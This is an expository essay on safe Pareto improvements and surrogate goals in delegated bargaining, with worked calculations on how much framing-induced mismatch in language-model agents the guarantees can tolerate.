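# Outcome correspondence in safe Pareto improvements and the framing sensitivity of language-model agents

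## Safe Pareto improvements and the assumption that equivalent games are played alike

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a strategic interaction that leaves no party worse off, however the original interaction would have turned out. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept for situations in which people, firms or states (the principals) delegate a decision to human or AI representatives. Principals with conflicting interests can agree to have their representatives play a less harmful game than the one they actually face. The agreement is safe only if the representatives play the replacement as they would have played the original. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026. The group values SPIs because they can make conflict less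 harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair.

A game in normal form lists the actions open to each player and the payoff to each player from every combination of actions. Each combination is an outcome. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it gives no player less, and the SPI literature usually includes the case where all payoffs are equal. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays the player more whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and game theorists have no agreed method for predicting which one, if any, the players will reach.

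### The Demand Game

The standard example comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, share a border desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise a military or send only its leader. The four possible actions are demand with military (DM), refrain with military (RM), demand with leader (DL) and refrain with leader (RL). In the table, Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

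| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries have armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If only one has an army, it can invade the other, so it gets 5 and the other gets −5. If both demand the desert but neither has an army, the dispute ends peacefully and they get 1 each.

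DM and RM both give a higher payoff than DL and RL against every action of the other side, so staying unarmed is strictly dominated. This leaves the top left quarter of the table, where each country would like to demand while the other refrains, but would rather refrain than fight. This reduced game has one equilibrium that favors Aliceland, one that favors Bobbesia, and a mixed one in which each country demands with probability 1/4. If each country aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both demand and they go to war.

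The two parliaments appoint commissions, led by Alice and Bob, to make the choice because they trust the commissions' strategic judgment more than their own. The instructions are public and binding. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do the best it can for the country, without knowing what demands this will lead to. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own, which separates this setting from most economic work on delegation.

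The parliaments could agree on an outcome in advance, but whether both accept a deal depends on what each expects without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so everybody knows that the default is mutual defection, and a binding agreement to cooperate is better for both. The Demand Game has no such obvious default. A deal to share the desert by committing to (RM, RM) would give each country 1. If both parliaments expect the mixed equilibrium, each expects 3/4 by default and the deal is attractive. If Aliceland expects Bob to back down, it expects 2 and will refuse. If both parliaments are that confident, no deal can satisfy them, because no outcome in the table gives the two countries more than 2 in total.

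Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, distinguish three obstacles here. The default may be unclear, the players may hold incompatible beliefs about it, or they may misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that in many games no equilibrium stands out. One could argue that the parliaments should expect the Demand Game's one symmetric equilibrium, but Oesterheld and Conitzer say they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

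Their way around it is to change the game and leave the bargaining to the commissions. The parliaments tell Alice and Bob to choose only between DL and RL, so that nobody raises an army. They also tell them to treat a clash of leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then play this transformed game:

| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Alice and Bob try to maximize these payoffs, perhaps because their pay depends on them. The countries' real interests are still given by the larger table, where (DL, DL) is worth 1 to each. The transformed game has the same payoffs as the armed part of the original, so one would expect the commissions to approach it the same way. If Bob would have backed down before, he should back down now. Only the result of a clash differs, because the two leaders now make incompatible demands without anyone dying.

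Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and collect 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider instructions of the form "if the other side's instruction matches this one, play the transformed game; otherwise play DM". A country that submits anything else faces DM and can get at most 0. Every outcome of the transformed game is really worth at least 0 to each country, so neither gains by deviating. They also prove a more general result. For any given SPI, some equilibrium of conditional instructions implements it, so long as default play gives each principal at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

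### Outcome correspondence

The formal definition needs some notation for what representatives do. Write G for the original game, G′ for the transformed game, and u for the principals' true payoffs. Let Π(G) be the outcome that results when the representatives play G. The principals do not know Π, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they cannot put probabilities on it either. G′ is an SPI on G if

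u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every principal. The SPI is strict if, in addition, at least one principal has a positive probability of doing strictly better. The true payoffs u appear on both sides, whatever payoffs the representatives have been told to pursue. The comparison is also partly counterfactual, because the representatives play only one of the two games.

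The "with certainty" requirement is demanding, but it means the principals don't have to forecast how the game will be played. A parliament might have a dozen theories of how its commission thinks and no idea how likely each one is. It can still prefer G′ if G′ does at least as well under every theory. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it lets principals agree on G′ even when they disagree about which theory is right.

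To establish such a guarantee one has to connect play in one game to play in the other. An outcome correspondence does this by means of a function Φ that assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of G′. The games stand in the correspondence, written G ~Φ G′, if

Π(G′) ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

Given the outcome that would have occurred in G, the outcome of G′ lies in the set that Φ assigns to it. If Φ assigns every outcome of G′ to each outcome of G, this claim is always true and carries no information, whereas if Φ assigns exactly one, the original outcome fully determines the new one. If Φ assigns the empty set to an outcome of G, that outcome never occurs. If G corresponds to a second game, and that game to a third, composing the two functions gives a correspondence from G to the third.

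Oesterheld and Conitzer call a correspondence Φ from G to G′ Pareto-improving if, for every outcome a of G, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal. They prove that G′ is an SPI on G exactly when a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from G to G′ exists. If such a Φ exists, the outcome of G′ always falls in Φ(Π(G)), and everything in that set is at least as good as Π(G) for every principal, so G′ is an SPI. Conversely, if G′ is an SPI, let Φ(a) contain all outcomes of G′ that are at least as good as a for every principal. By the definition of an SPI, the outcome of G′ always falls in Φ(Π(G)).

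The second half of the proof shows how closely the outcomes of the two games must correspond for the guarantee to hold. In the Demand Game, all four outcomes of the transformed game are better for both countries than war, so Φ(DM, DM) can contain all of them. For (DM, RM), worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, only (DL, RL) is at least as good for both countries, so if Alice would have won the desert in the original game, she must also win it in the transformed game.

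The theorem clarifies what a proof of safety requires, but it does not make any particular game safe. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a correspondence is a claim about how the representatives choose, and whether it holds generally depends on which representatives the principals use. If two parliaments have the same payoff tables but different commissions, the same replacement could be an SPI for one and not for the other.

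### The two assumptions

Because the principals know so little about Π, Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two general assumptions about it. The elimination assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action does not change what they play. The isomorphism assumption is that if two games are isomorphic and neither contains a strictly dominated action, representatives play them isomorphically.

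Two games are isomorphic if they become identical after one renames the actions and rescales each player's payoffs. More exactly, there has to be a one-to-one matching Φᵢ between each player i's actions in the two games, together with a positive number λᵢ and a constant cᵢ, such that

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ₁(a₁), …, Φₙ(aₙ)) + cᵢ

for every outcome. Here uᵢ and u′ᵢ are player i's payoffs in the two games. The rescaling is harmless in theory because payoffs represent preferences, including preferences over gambles, and those preferences do not change when one multiplies all the numbers by a positive factor or adds a constant to them. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper includes two versions of the game of Chicken in which every payoff x in one becomes 2x + 4 in the other, and they consider it plausible that the same two people would play both alike.

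From these assumptions the SPI for the Demand Game follows in a few steps.

1. In the original game, DM and RM strictly dominate DL and RL for both countries. By the elimination assumption, the commissions never play DL or RL, and they would play the game the same way if those actions did not exist. The original therefore corresponds to its top left quarter, with each of the four armed outcomes matched to itself.
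2. Neither that quarter nor the transformed game contains a strictly dominated action. The two are isomorphic if one renames DM as DL and RM as RL, with every λᵢ equal to 1 and every cᵢ equal to 0. No other renaming works. By the isomorphism assumption, the commissions play (DL, DL) in the transformed game exactly when they would have played (DM, DM) in the reduced one, and so on for the other outcomes.
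3. Chaining the two correspondences gives one from the full original game to the transformed game.
4. It remains to compare the countries' true payoffs, outcome by outcome.

| What would have happened | True payoffs | What happens instead | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −3, −3 | (DL, DL) | 1, 1 |
| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 |

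No player is worse off in any row, so the correspondence is Pareto-improving and the transformed game is an SPI. The improvement is strict if the original game had any chance of ending in war. The argument does not use an estimate of how likely war was or a view about who would have backed down.

Finding an SPI is usually harder than checking one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI derivable from these assumptions is NP-complete even for two players, so no known algorithm is fast on all such games. The assumptions can also be too weak to yield a useful SPI. If Aliceland had a second military option with the same payoffs as DM against an armed opponent, the assumptions would no longer yield one, although intuitively a duplicate action should make no difference. Handling this case would require a further assumption about duplicates.

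The elimination assumption is close to orthodox game theory. No Nash equilibrium uses an action that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions removes, and the order of elimination does not affect which actions remain. Order does matter for weakly dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, so extending the assumption to them would produce contradictions. Elimination also becomes doubtful when the representatives can make further commitments or will meet again. For example, a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may have good reason to cooperate.

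The isomorphism assumption, too, has a precedent in a similar requirement that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for theories of equilibrium selection. Play cannot be required to respect every isomorphism, because some symmetric games would make that impossible. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself when Rock is renamed Paper, Paper is renamed Scissors and Scissors is renamed Rock. If play had to respect that renaming, anyone who played Rock would also have to play Paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play respects some isomorphism between the two games. They show that this is enough for SPIs, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

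A more serious worry is that people use labels and context to coordinate, as Thomas Schelling argued in his work on focal points. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that relevant context should count as additional information about the game and would have to be translated along with the actions. They assume that no such context is present.

They use a thought experiment to show that a representative could satisfy both assumptions at once. Each representative owns a book. Every page describes a game without strictly dominated actions, numbers the actions and recommends one of them to the reader. Every game without strictly dominated actions is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page, so the book would have infinitely many pages. Given a new game, the representative crosses out dominated actions until none are left, finds the page with the isomorphic game, matches the remaining actions to the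 numbers on that page, and follows the recommendation. If several matchings are possible, all representatives use the same fixed rule to choose among them.

These representatives satisfy the elimination assumption because a game with a dominated action reduces to the same game as the version without it, and so leads to the same page. They satisfy the isomorphism assumption because isomorphic games also share a page, and therefore a recommendation. The assumptions are thus consistent. The two books contain the same games but need not give compatible advice. Alice's and Bob's copies might both recommend demanding, in which case the original game ends in war and the transformed one in a harmless clash. The assumptions therefore don't require good play or successful coordination, but they do require each representative to decide from the payoff structure alone. The thought experiment gives no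 reason to think that any actual person or machine does this.

Some later work builds the assumptions into the definition of an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) count one game as an SPI on another if, after elimination, the two are isomorphic and every outcome of the new game is at least as good as its counterpart, with at least one strictly better. This definition is convenient for mathematics because it can be checked from the payoff tables alone. But a game that passes the check protects the principals only if the actual players satisfy the assumptions. The older definition refers to what the representatives would do, so it is more useful when it is unclear whether they satisfy the assumptions.

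Delegation must also be credible. Bobbesia needs to know that Alice will treat a clash of leaders as if it were war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, observe that this seems to require a high degree of transparency about how a representative makes decisions. They propose commitments that outsiders can verify by watching the game. One example is a token game, in which the players commit in advance to turn the result of their symbolic moves into real actions. These commitments remove the need to inspect a representative's goals, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld still make essentially the same two assumptions about play.

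### Surrogate goals

The idea predates the formal theory and began as a way to deflect threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent defends as it defends its real ones, but whose violation would not harm its principal. In an example from *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017), an agent who faces death threats comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the extortionist follows through, the extortionist makes the sphere and the agent survives.

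*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent, and Alice wants him out of the local market. She threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business if he stays. This is the default threat, and it targets something Bob really values. Bob now instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on such advertising. Alice can then make a surrogate threat to burn the money, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make Bob's agent withdraw. If the agent stands firm and Alice carries out the surrogate threat, she loses $100, as she would have under the default threat, but Bob's reputation is unharmed.

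Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs. The correspondence they need is that the agent gives in to a surrogate threat exactly when it would have given in to the matching default threat. If it gives in more readily, Bob loses his market in cases where he would have kept it. If it gives in less readily, Alice has a reason to go back to the advertising. Baumann similarly warns that a change that leaves threateners worse off may provoke punishment aimed at the agent's original goals, so he wants the change to leave threats exactly as attractive as they were.

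Even with a perfect match, Alice is only indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that committing the agent to be slightly less likely to give in to default threats could fix this. But if Alice fails to notice the surrogate goal and threatens the advertising anyway, this commitment makes the agent's behavior worse.

In this example, only Bob changes his agent's instructions. The Demand Game is closer to what the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes as a bilateral surrogate goal, because both countries teach their representatives to fear an event that harms neither country. In both cases, the representative protects its principal by reacting to something harmless as strongly as it would if that thing were harmful.

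### Games as text

Π takes a game as its input. A game here is a set of actions and a table of payoffs, and two descriptions of the same table count as the same game. A language model receives only a text that describes the situation, names the available actions and perhaps gives some numbers, and it produces more text. Transforming the game therefore also changes the prompt. When two parliaments replace the Demand Game with its transformed version, their representatives get different instructions: the armies are missing from the story, the actions have new names, and a clash that sounds harmless has the payoff of a war. Bob's agent reads about burning money instead of an advertising campaign.

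*Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, defines a framing of a game as payoff-equivalent if it presents the same actions and payoffs up to a known relabeling. The benchmark records how often a model chooses each action given the game, the framing, the prompt template and the generation settings, whereas Π depends only on the game. A framing effect is a change in behavior caused by the presentation while the actions and payoffs stay equivalent. The isomorphism assumption amounts to saying that representatives show no framing effects.

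Language models may not play equivalent games alike. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such models learn to continue text, so the style of the input may influence the answer. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation rates in five commercial models shifted substantially when only the scale of the payoffs changed. Anyone who wants to use an SPI with such agents needs to know whether a model will play the transformed game as it would have played the original.

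## What must match when the agent is a language model, and how much error is tolerable

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent built on such a model may therefore demand the desert on one run and refrain on the next, even with the same prompt. Outcome correspondence requires that Π(G′) lie in Φ(Π(G)) with certainty, and it is not obvious what this means when the agent's choice can vary between runs.

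Suppose two such agents play the Demand Game and each independently demands with probability 0.3. If they play twice, each agent repeats its choice with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and both repeat theirs with probability 0.58², or about 0.34. If certainty required separate runs to agree, the Demand Game would not correspond even to an exact copy of itself.

The definition does not require this. Oesterheld and Conitzer model Π(G) as a single random variable, and their proof that every game corresponds to itself uses only the fact that Π(G) = Π(G). Because the principals play only one of the two games, the correspondence is a claim about one real outcome and one counterfactual outcome, and no experiment can observe both on the same occasion. They describe such claims as qualitative beliefs. One can be confident that if one game ended in o, another would end in o′, without knowing how likely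 o is.

### Matching frequencies instead of outcomes

An experimenter can observe how often each outcome occurs in each game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) write the isomorphism assumption as an equation, φ(Π(G)) = Π(G′), where φ is an isomorphism that translates outcomes of the original game into outcomes of the transformed one. For an agent that samples its answers, a natural replacement is to require that the two sides have the same probability distribution. If the original game would end in war 9% of the time, the transformed game should end in a clash of leaders 9% of the time, and likewise for the other outcomes.

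If the distributions match, one can pair the random draws in the two games so that the correspondence holds every time. In this sense, the weaker condition recovers the stronger one. In the Demand Game, for example, each agent could draw a number between 0 and 1 before learning which game it will play, and demand if the number is below 0.3. Each agent would then make the same choice in both games, whatever number it drew.

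Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar device in their thought experiment about representatives who follow a book of recommended actions. They concede that deterministic play is implausible in games like Rock–Paper–Scissors, and suggest imagining that the randomization happened when the book was printed, so that the printed book fixes what its owner would do in every game. For repeated use, the book could contain a sequence of random actions.

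Real sampling software doesn't pair draws this way, but the pairing doesn't affect the chances that the principals face. If every paired draw gives Aliceland at least as much in the transformed game as in the original, then its chance of reaching any given payoff level is at least as high in the transformed game. This conclusion is only about frequencies, so it remains true if the two games' draws are independent. With independent draws, the principals do lose the guarantee that the transformed game is at least as good on each occasion. Aliceland might lose the desert in the transformed game when it would have won it in the original, but this could also happen if it played the original game a minute later.

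The theorem that links SPIs to outcome correspondence also applies to agents that respond to text. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it does not depend on Π(G) and Π(G′) being the results of games, and that an analogous result holds for any random variables. Π(G) can therefore be the outcome produced by one set of prompts and Π(G′) the outcome produced by another. They also warn that informative correspondences seem hard to establish once the representatives receive other kinds of instructions.

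The frequencies have to match in each situation, not just on average. Suppose an agent gives in to two default threats 90% and 30% of the time, and to the matching surrogate threats 30% and 90% of the time. Both pairs average 60%, but the agent has become much tougher in the first situation and much softer in the second. In their experiments on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by squaring the difference between the two probabilities of giving in for each scenario, then averaging the squares over scenarios.

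### Measuring the mismatch

Real agents will not match exactly. A convenient measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance between the translated distribution of the original game and the distribution of the transformed game:

e = ½ · Σ |P(φ(Π(G)) = b) − P(Π(G′) = b)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes b of the transformed game. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If an agent demands with probability 0.3 in one game and 0.4 in the other, its choices are at distance 0.1.

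With the best possible pairing, the correspondence holds with probability 1 − e. In the example, suppose the agent draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1, and demands in the original game if it is below 0.3 and in the transformed game if it is below 0.4. The choices differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.4. No pairing can make them differ less often, because the agent demands ten percentage points more often in the transformed game. The same method works with more than two outcomes. For each outcome, we pair as much probability as the two distributions share, and the total left unpaired is e.

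Errors add up across agents. If two agents choose independently and their individual choices are at distances e₁ and e₂, one can pair each agent's draws separately so that both match with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂), which makes the joint mismatch at most e₁ + e₂. This bound no longer follows if the agents talk before choosing, because a small change in one agent's opening message might change the other's decision. Errors also add up across the steps of a proof. The Demand Game argument has two steps, deleting the dominated actions and then renaming the remaining ones, so a mismatch of 0.05 in each step allows up to 0.10 overall.

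Switching off the randomness, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, can make the mismatch much larger. For example, an agent that answers with a single word might demand with probability 0.49 in the original game and 0.51 in the transformed one. The distance is 0.02 when the agent samples its answer, but 1 when it always gives the more probable answer, because it then refrains in the original game and demands in the transformed one.

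### How much mismatch the gain can absorb

Even a small mismatch breaks the original guarantee that no principal can end up worse off. A weaker guarantee, that no principal is worse off in expectation, may still hold. The condition below for this weaker guarantee follows directly from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Suppose the isomorphism φ of a transformed game changes the true payoffs of only one outcome, conflict, as in the Demand Game. Let Δᵢ be player i's gain when the harmless replacement occurs instead of conflict, and let Rᵢ be player i's highest true payoff in the transformed game minus the lowest.

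1. If play matched exactly, player i's expected payoff would rise by P(conflict) · Δᵢ, because nothing else changes.
2. With the best pairing, play fails to match with probability e. Each failure replaces one outcome of the transformed game with another, which costs player i at most Rᵢ.
3. The expected loss from mismatches is therefore at most e · Rᵢ.

Player i is at least as well off in expectation as in the original game if

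P(conflict) · Δᵢ ≥ e · Rᵢ.

If φ improves several outcomes, the left side becomes their average improvement. Using the representatives' instructed payoffs instead of the true ones would greatly exaggerate the range, because a clash is still a disaster under the instructed payoffs.

When e = 0, the condition holds whatever the probability of conflict is, so the principals need no forecast. When e is positive, each principal needs a lower bound on how likely conflict would have been, which brings back some of the forecasting that SPIs were supposed to avoid. A lower bound is less than a full forecast, since it doesn't require a view about who would have backed down. But a parliament that is sure the other side will back down puts the probability of conflict at zero, so it expects to gain nothing from the SPI and can't tolerate any mismatch that would leave it worse off. Such overconfident parliaments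 are among the main reasons for wanting an SPI.

### The Demand Game with drifting agents

In the conference version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoff from war at −5 for each country instead of −3. The other payoffs are the same: 2 and 0 if only one side demands, and 1 each if both refrain. The calculations here use −5. Suppose again that each agent independently demands with probability 0.3. In the original game, each country expects

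0.09 · (−5) + 0.21 · 2 + 0.21 · 0 + 0.49 · 1 = 0.46.

If the agents demand as often in the transformed game as in the original, each country's expected payoff is 1, because a clash is now worth 1 to both. The gain is 0.54, which equals P(conflict) · Δᵢ because war has probability 0.09 and replacing it with a harmless clash is worth 6. True payoffs in the transformed game range from 0 to 2, so the general condition allows a mismatch of up to 0.54 / 2 = 0.27.

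Now suppose that Alice's agent still demands with probability 0.3 in the transformed game, but Bob's agent demands with probability q. Aliceland expects

0.3q · 1 + 0.3(1 − q) · 2 + 0.7q · 0 + 0.7(1 − q) · 1 = 1.3 − q.

This falls below 0.46 once q exceeds 0.84, so the arrangement leaves Aliceland worse off only if Bob's agent goes from demanding 30% of the time to demanding more than 84% of the time. Since only one agent has changed, the mismatch equals the change in how often it demands, so the actual tolerance is 0.54, twice the general bound.

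The difference arises because the bound assumes that every mismatch takes a country from its best outcome, 2, to its worst, 0. When Bob's agent demands instead of refraining, Aliceland loses only 1. It gets 1 instead of 2 if its own agent demands, and 0 instead of 1 if its own agent refrains. When both agents drift, the mismatch needed to cancel Aliceland's gain can be closer to the bound. If Alice's agent stops demanding and Bob's demands with probability 0.54, Aliceland's expected payoff falls back to 0.46 with a joint mismatch of 0.33. For these starting frequencies, no smaller mismatch can cancel its gain.

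More generally, if Aliceland's agent demands with probability p and Bobbesia's with probability q in the transformed game, Aliceland expects 1 + p − q and Bobbesia expects 1 + q − p. If both probabilities drift by the same amount, each country still expects 1, which is much better than 0.46, even if both agents end up demanding every time. A country expects less than 1 when the other side's agent becomes more likely to demand than its own. The expected payoffs always add up to 2, so whatever one country loses from this drift, the other gains. The losing country is worse off than before only if it loses more than it gained from avoiding war.

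The tolerable error depends heavily on how likely war was by default. If each agent would have demanded with probability p, each country gains 6p² from matched play.

| Default probability of demanding | Probability of war | Gain to each country, and tolerable one-sided rise | General bound on the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

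The tolerable error is very small when the agents are cautious. If both demand only 10% of the time, a rise to just over 16% by one agent makes the other side worse off. Once the default probability reaches 1/3, no increase in the other agent's demands can make a country worse off than it was, provided its own agent stays the same. The tolerable error also depends on the severity of war. With the journal version's war payoff of −3, the agents in the first example could tolerate a one-sided rise of 0.36 instead of 0.54, and the general bound would be 0.18. Whether a framing effect is tolerable thus depends on both the game and the size of the effect, which experiments have to measure.

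### Harmless and harmful slips

The calculations in expectation allow gains on some occasions to make up for losses on others. To stay closer to the original promise, one can check which individual mismatches leave a country worse off. The next table compares every outcome of the original game with every outcome that might replace it. Each entry gives the change in Aliceland's true payoff, then Bobbesia's.

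| What would have happened | (DL, DL) happens | (DL, RL) happens | (RL, DL) happens | (RL, RL) happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | +6, +6 | +7, +5 | +5, +7 | +6, +6 |
| (DM, RM) | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | −2, +2 | −1, +1 |
| (RM, DM) | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| (RM, RM) | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

As before, any outcome can safely replace war, but a one-sided demand must map to itself. If both sides would have refrained, having both demand instead does no harm, because a clash of leaders is worth the same as mutual restraint.

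Total variation distance counts every departure from φ, whether or not it harms anyone. Suppose two agents who would each have demanded with probability 0.3 both always demand in the transformed game. The distance is then 0.91, but the change harms a country only if the original game would have ended in a one-sided demand, which has probability 0.42. Judged by distance alone, this pair would look far more dangerous than a pair at distance 0.33 whose drift all favors one side.

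In the Demand Game, unlike in some other games, a clash in the transformed game is as good as mutual restraint. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give a version of Chicken in which a clash is worse. Both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, the darer gets 5 and the swerver gets 1. One player also has a strictly dominated option to concede. By committing to payments and joint randomization, the players can replace this game with a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Both players then get −2 if both dare and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, the darer gets 5 and the swerver gets 3.

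Because this SPI improves more than the worst outcome, some errors that would do harm in the Demand Game are harmless here. If both players would have swerved by default, for 3 each, and only one dares in the token game, neither is worse off. But mutual daring still harms both players, and a shared drift toward daring is harmless only if the outcome that replaces conflict is harmless. Suppose both agents dare with probability 0.3 by default, so that each player expects 1.92. If both agents dare more often in the token game, both players are worse off than under the default once that rate exceeds about 59%.

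### Threats leave less room for error

In the Demand Game, conditional instructions hold both countries to the transformed game. A surrogate goal usually lacks this protection, so the threatener can choose between the surrogate threat and the default threat after seeing how the target's agent responds. The correspondence therefore has to be good enough to keep the surrogate threat attractive to the threatener.

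Let V be the value to Alice of getting what she demands, c the cost to her of carrying out her threat, and g the probability that Bob's agent gives in. If Alice always carries out a threat that the agent has refused, her expected gain from making it is

gV − (1 − g)c.

In the earlier example, Alice can spend $100 on negative advertising or burn $100. Suppose that Bob's withdrawal from the market is also worth $100 to her. If the agent gives in to the advertising threat with probability 0.6, Alice expects to gain 60 − 40 = $20. She expects the same gain from the surrogate threat to burn money if the agent gives in to it equally often. But if the agent gives in to the surrogate threat with probability only 0.5, her expected gain from it is 50 − 50 = $0, so she will go back to threatening the advertising campaign.

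A drop of ten percentage points thus removes the whole benefit of the surrogate goal, and a drop of one point does too if Alice knows about it. When the two threats cost the same, Alice's gains from them differ by (V + c) times the difference in the probabilities of giving in. She therefore prefers whichever threat works more often, so no drop is tolerable.

Errors in the other direction also hurt Bob. If the agent gives in to surrogate threats with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, Alice keeps using them, but Bob loses the market more often. He may still be better off than without the surrogate goal, because the agent's refusals no longer lead to an advertising campaign. Suppose that withdrawing and suffering the campaign would each cost him $100. Once Alice makes a threat, he is certain to lose $100 by default, but expects to lose $70 with the surrogate goal.

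The bigger danger is that an agent that gives in more often to surrogate threats will attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. With V = c = $100, a threat is profitable only if the agent gives in more than half the time. Suppose it gives in to default threats with probability 0.45, so that Alice has no reason to threaten anything. If it gives in to surrogate threats with probability 0.55, she expects to gain $10 from threatening to burn money. Bob, who would have lost nothing, now expects to lose $55. Squared error, which Oesterheld and colleagues use, is the same for upward and downward errors of equal size, even though they cause different problems.

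### Making the surrogate more attractive to threaten

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, considers the related difficulty that each side may have private information. The threatener may know more about how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, and the target may know more about how bad each would be. The target may therefore choose a surrogate goal that it expects the threatener to prefer to threaten, when the threatener, given what it knows, will threaten the original goal instead. Baumann suggests making the surrogate more "threatener-friendly", so that the threatener still prefers to threaten it despite some uncertainty. The same remedy can allow for errors in a language model's responses, although Baumann was not writing about those.

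One way to do this is to have the agent give in slightly more often to surrogate threats. Suppose the agent's probability of giving in may be up to 0.05 above or below its target, and Bob knows this. If he aims for 0.65 instead of 0.6, the actual probability will be between 0.60 and 0.70, so Alice never has a reason to prefer the default threat. With the same costs to Bob as before, this margin costs him $5 per threat on average and $10 at worst. That is clearly worth it, because he avoids a 40% chance of a $100 advertising campaign. If the agent already gave in to 95% of threats, the campaign would cost only $5 in expectation, and the same margin would cancel the whole benefit.

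Another way is to make the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk allows for this in its definition of concession equivalence. A target's policy is concession-equivalent if the target is equally likely to give in to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible threat against its real goal that costs the threatener some fixed multiple of what the surrogate costs. Bob could tell his agent to treat burning $80 as it would treat spending $100 on advertising. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice now expects to gain 60 − 32 = $28 from the surrogate threat. She will prefer it to the default threat as long as the agent gives in to it more than about 55.6% of the time, so the $20 discount lets the rate fall by up to about 4.4 percentage points.

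In the agenda, such a discount is meant to compensate threateners for the risk that the target does not care about the surrogate. They might doubt that it does because, as Baumann explains, observers learn about an agent's values largely from its behavior, and an agent should ideally spend nothing on its surrogate goal outside of threats. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob's agent would ignore the surrogate threat, so she puts the probability that it gives in at 0.54 instead of 0.6. To gain the same $20 as from the default threat, she would need to be able to make the surrogate threat with only about $74 at risk. Modest doubt thus requires a discount of about a quarter, even if the agent actually responds to both threats in exactly the same way.

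Lowering the cost of the surrogate threat to Alice also makes Bob a more attractive target. When the threat costs her $80 instead of $100, it becomes profitable if the agent gives in more than 44% of the time, instead of 50%. Baumann describes this as a tradeoff between deflecting threats more reliably and having a worse bargaining position. He notes that an infinitesimal concession would be enough without private information. For a language-model agent, the concession also has to cover the error in its responses, so a more consistent agent needs a smaller concession.

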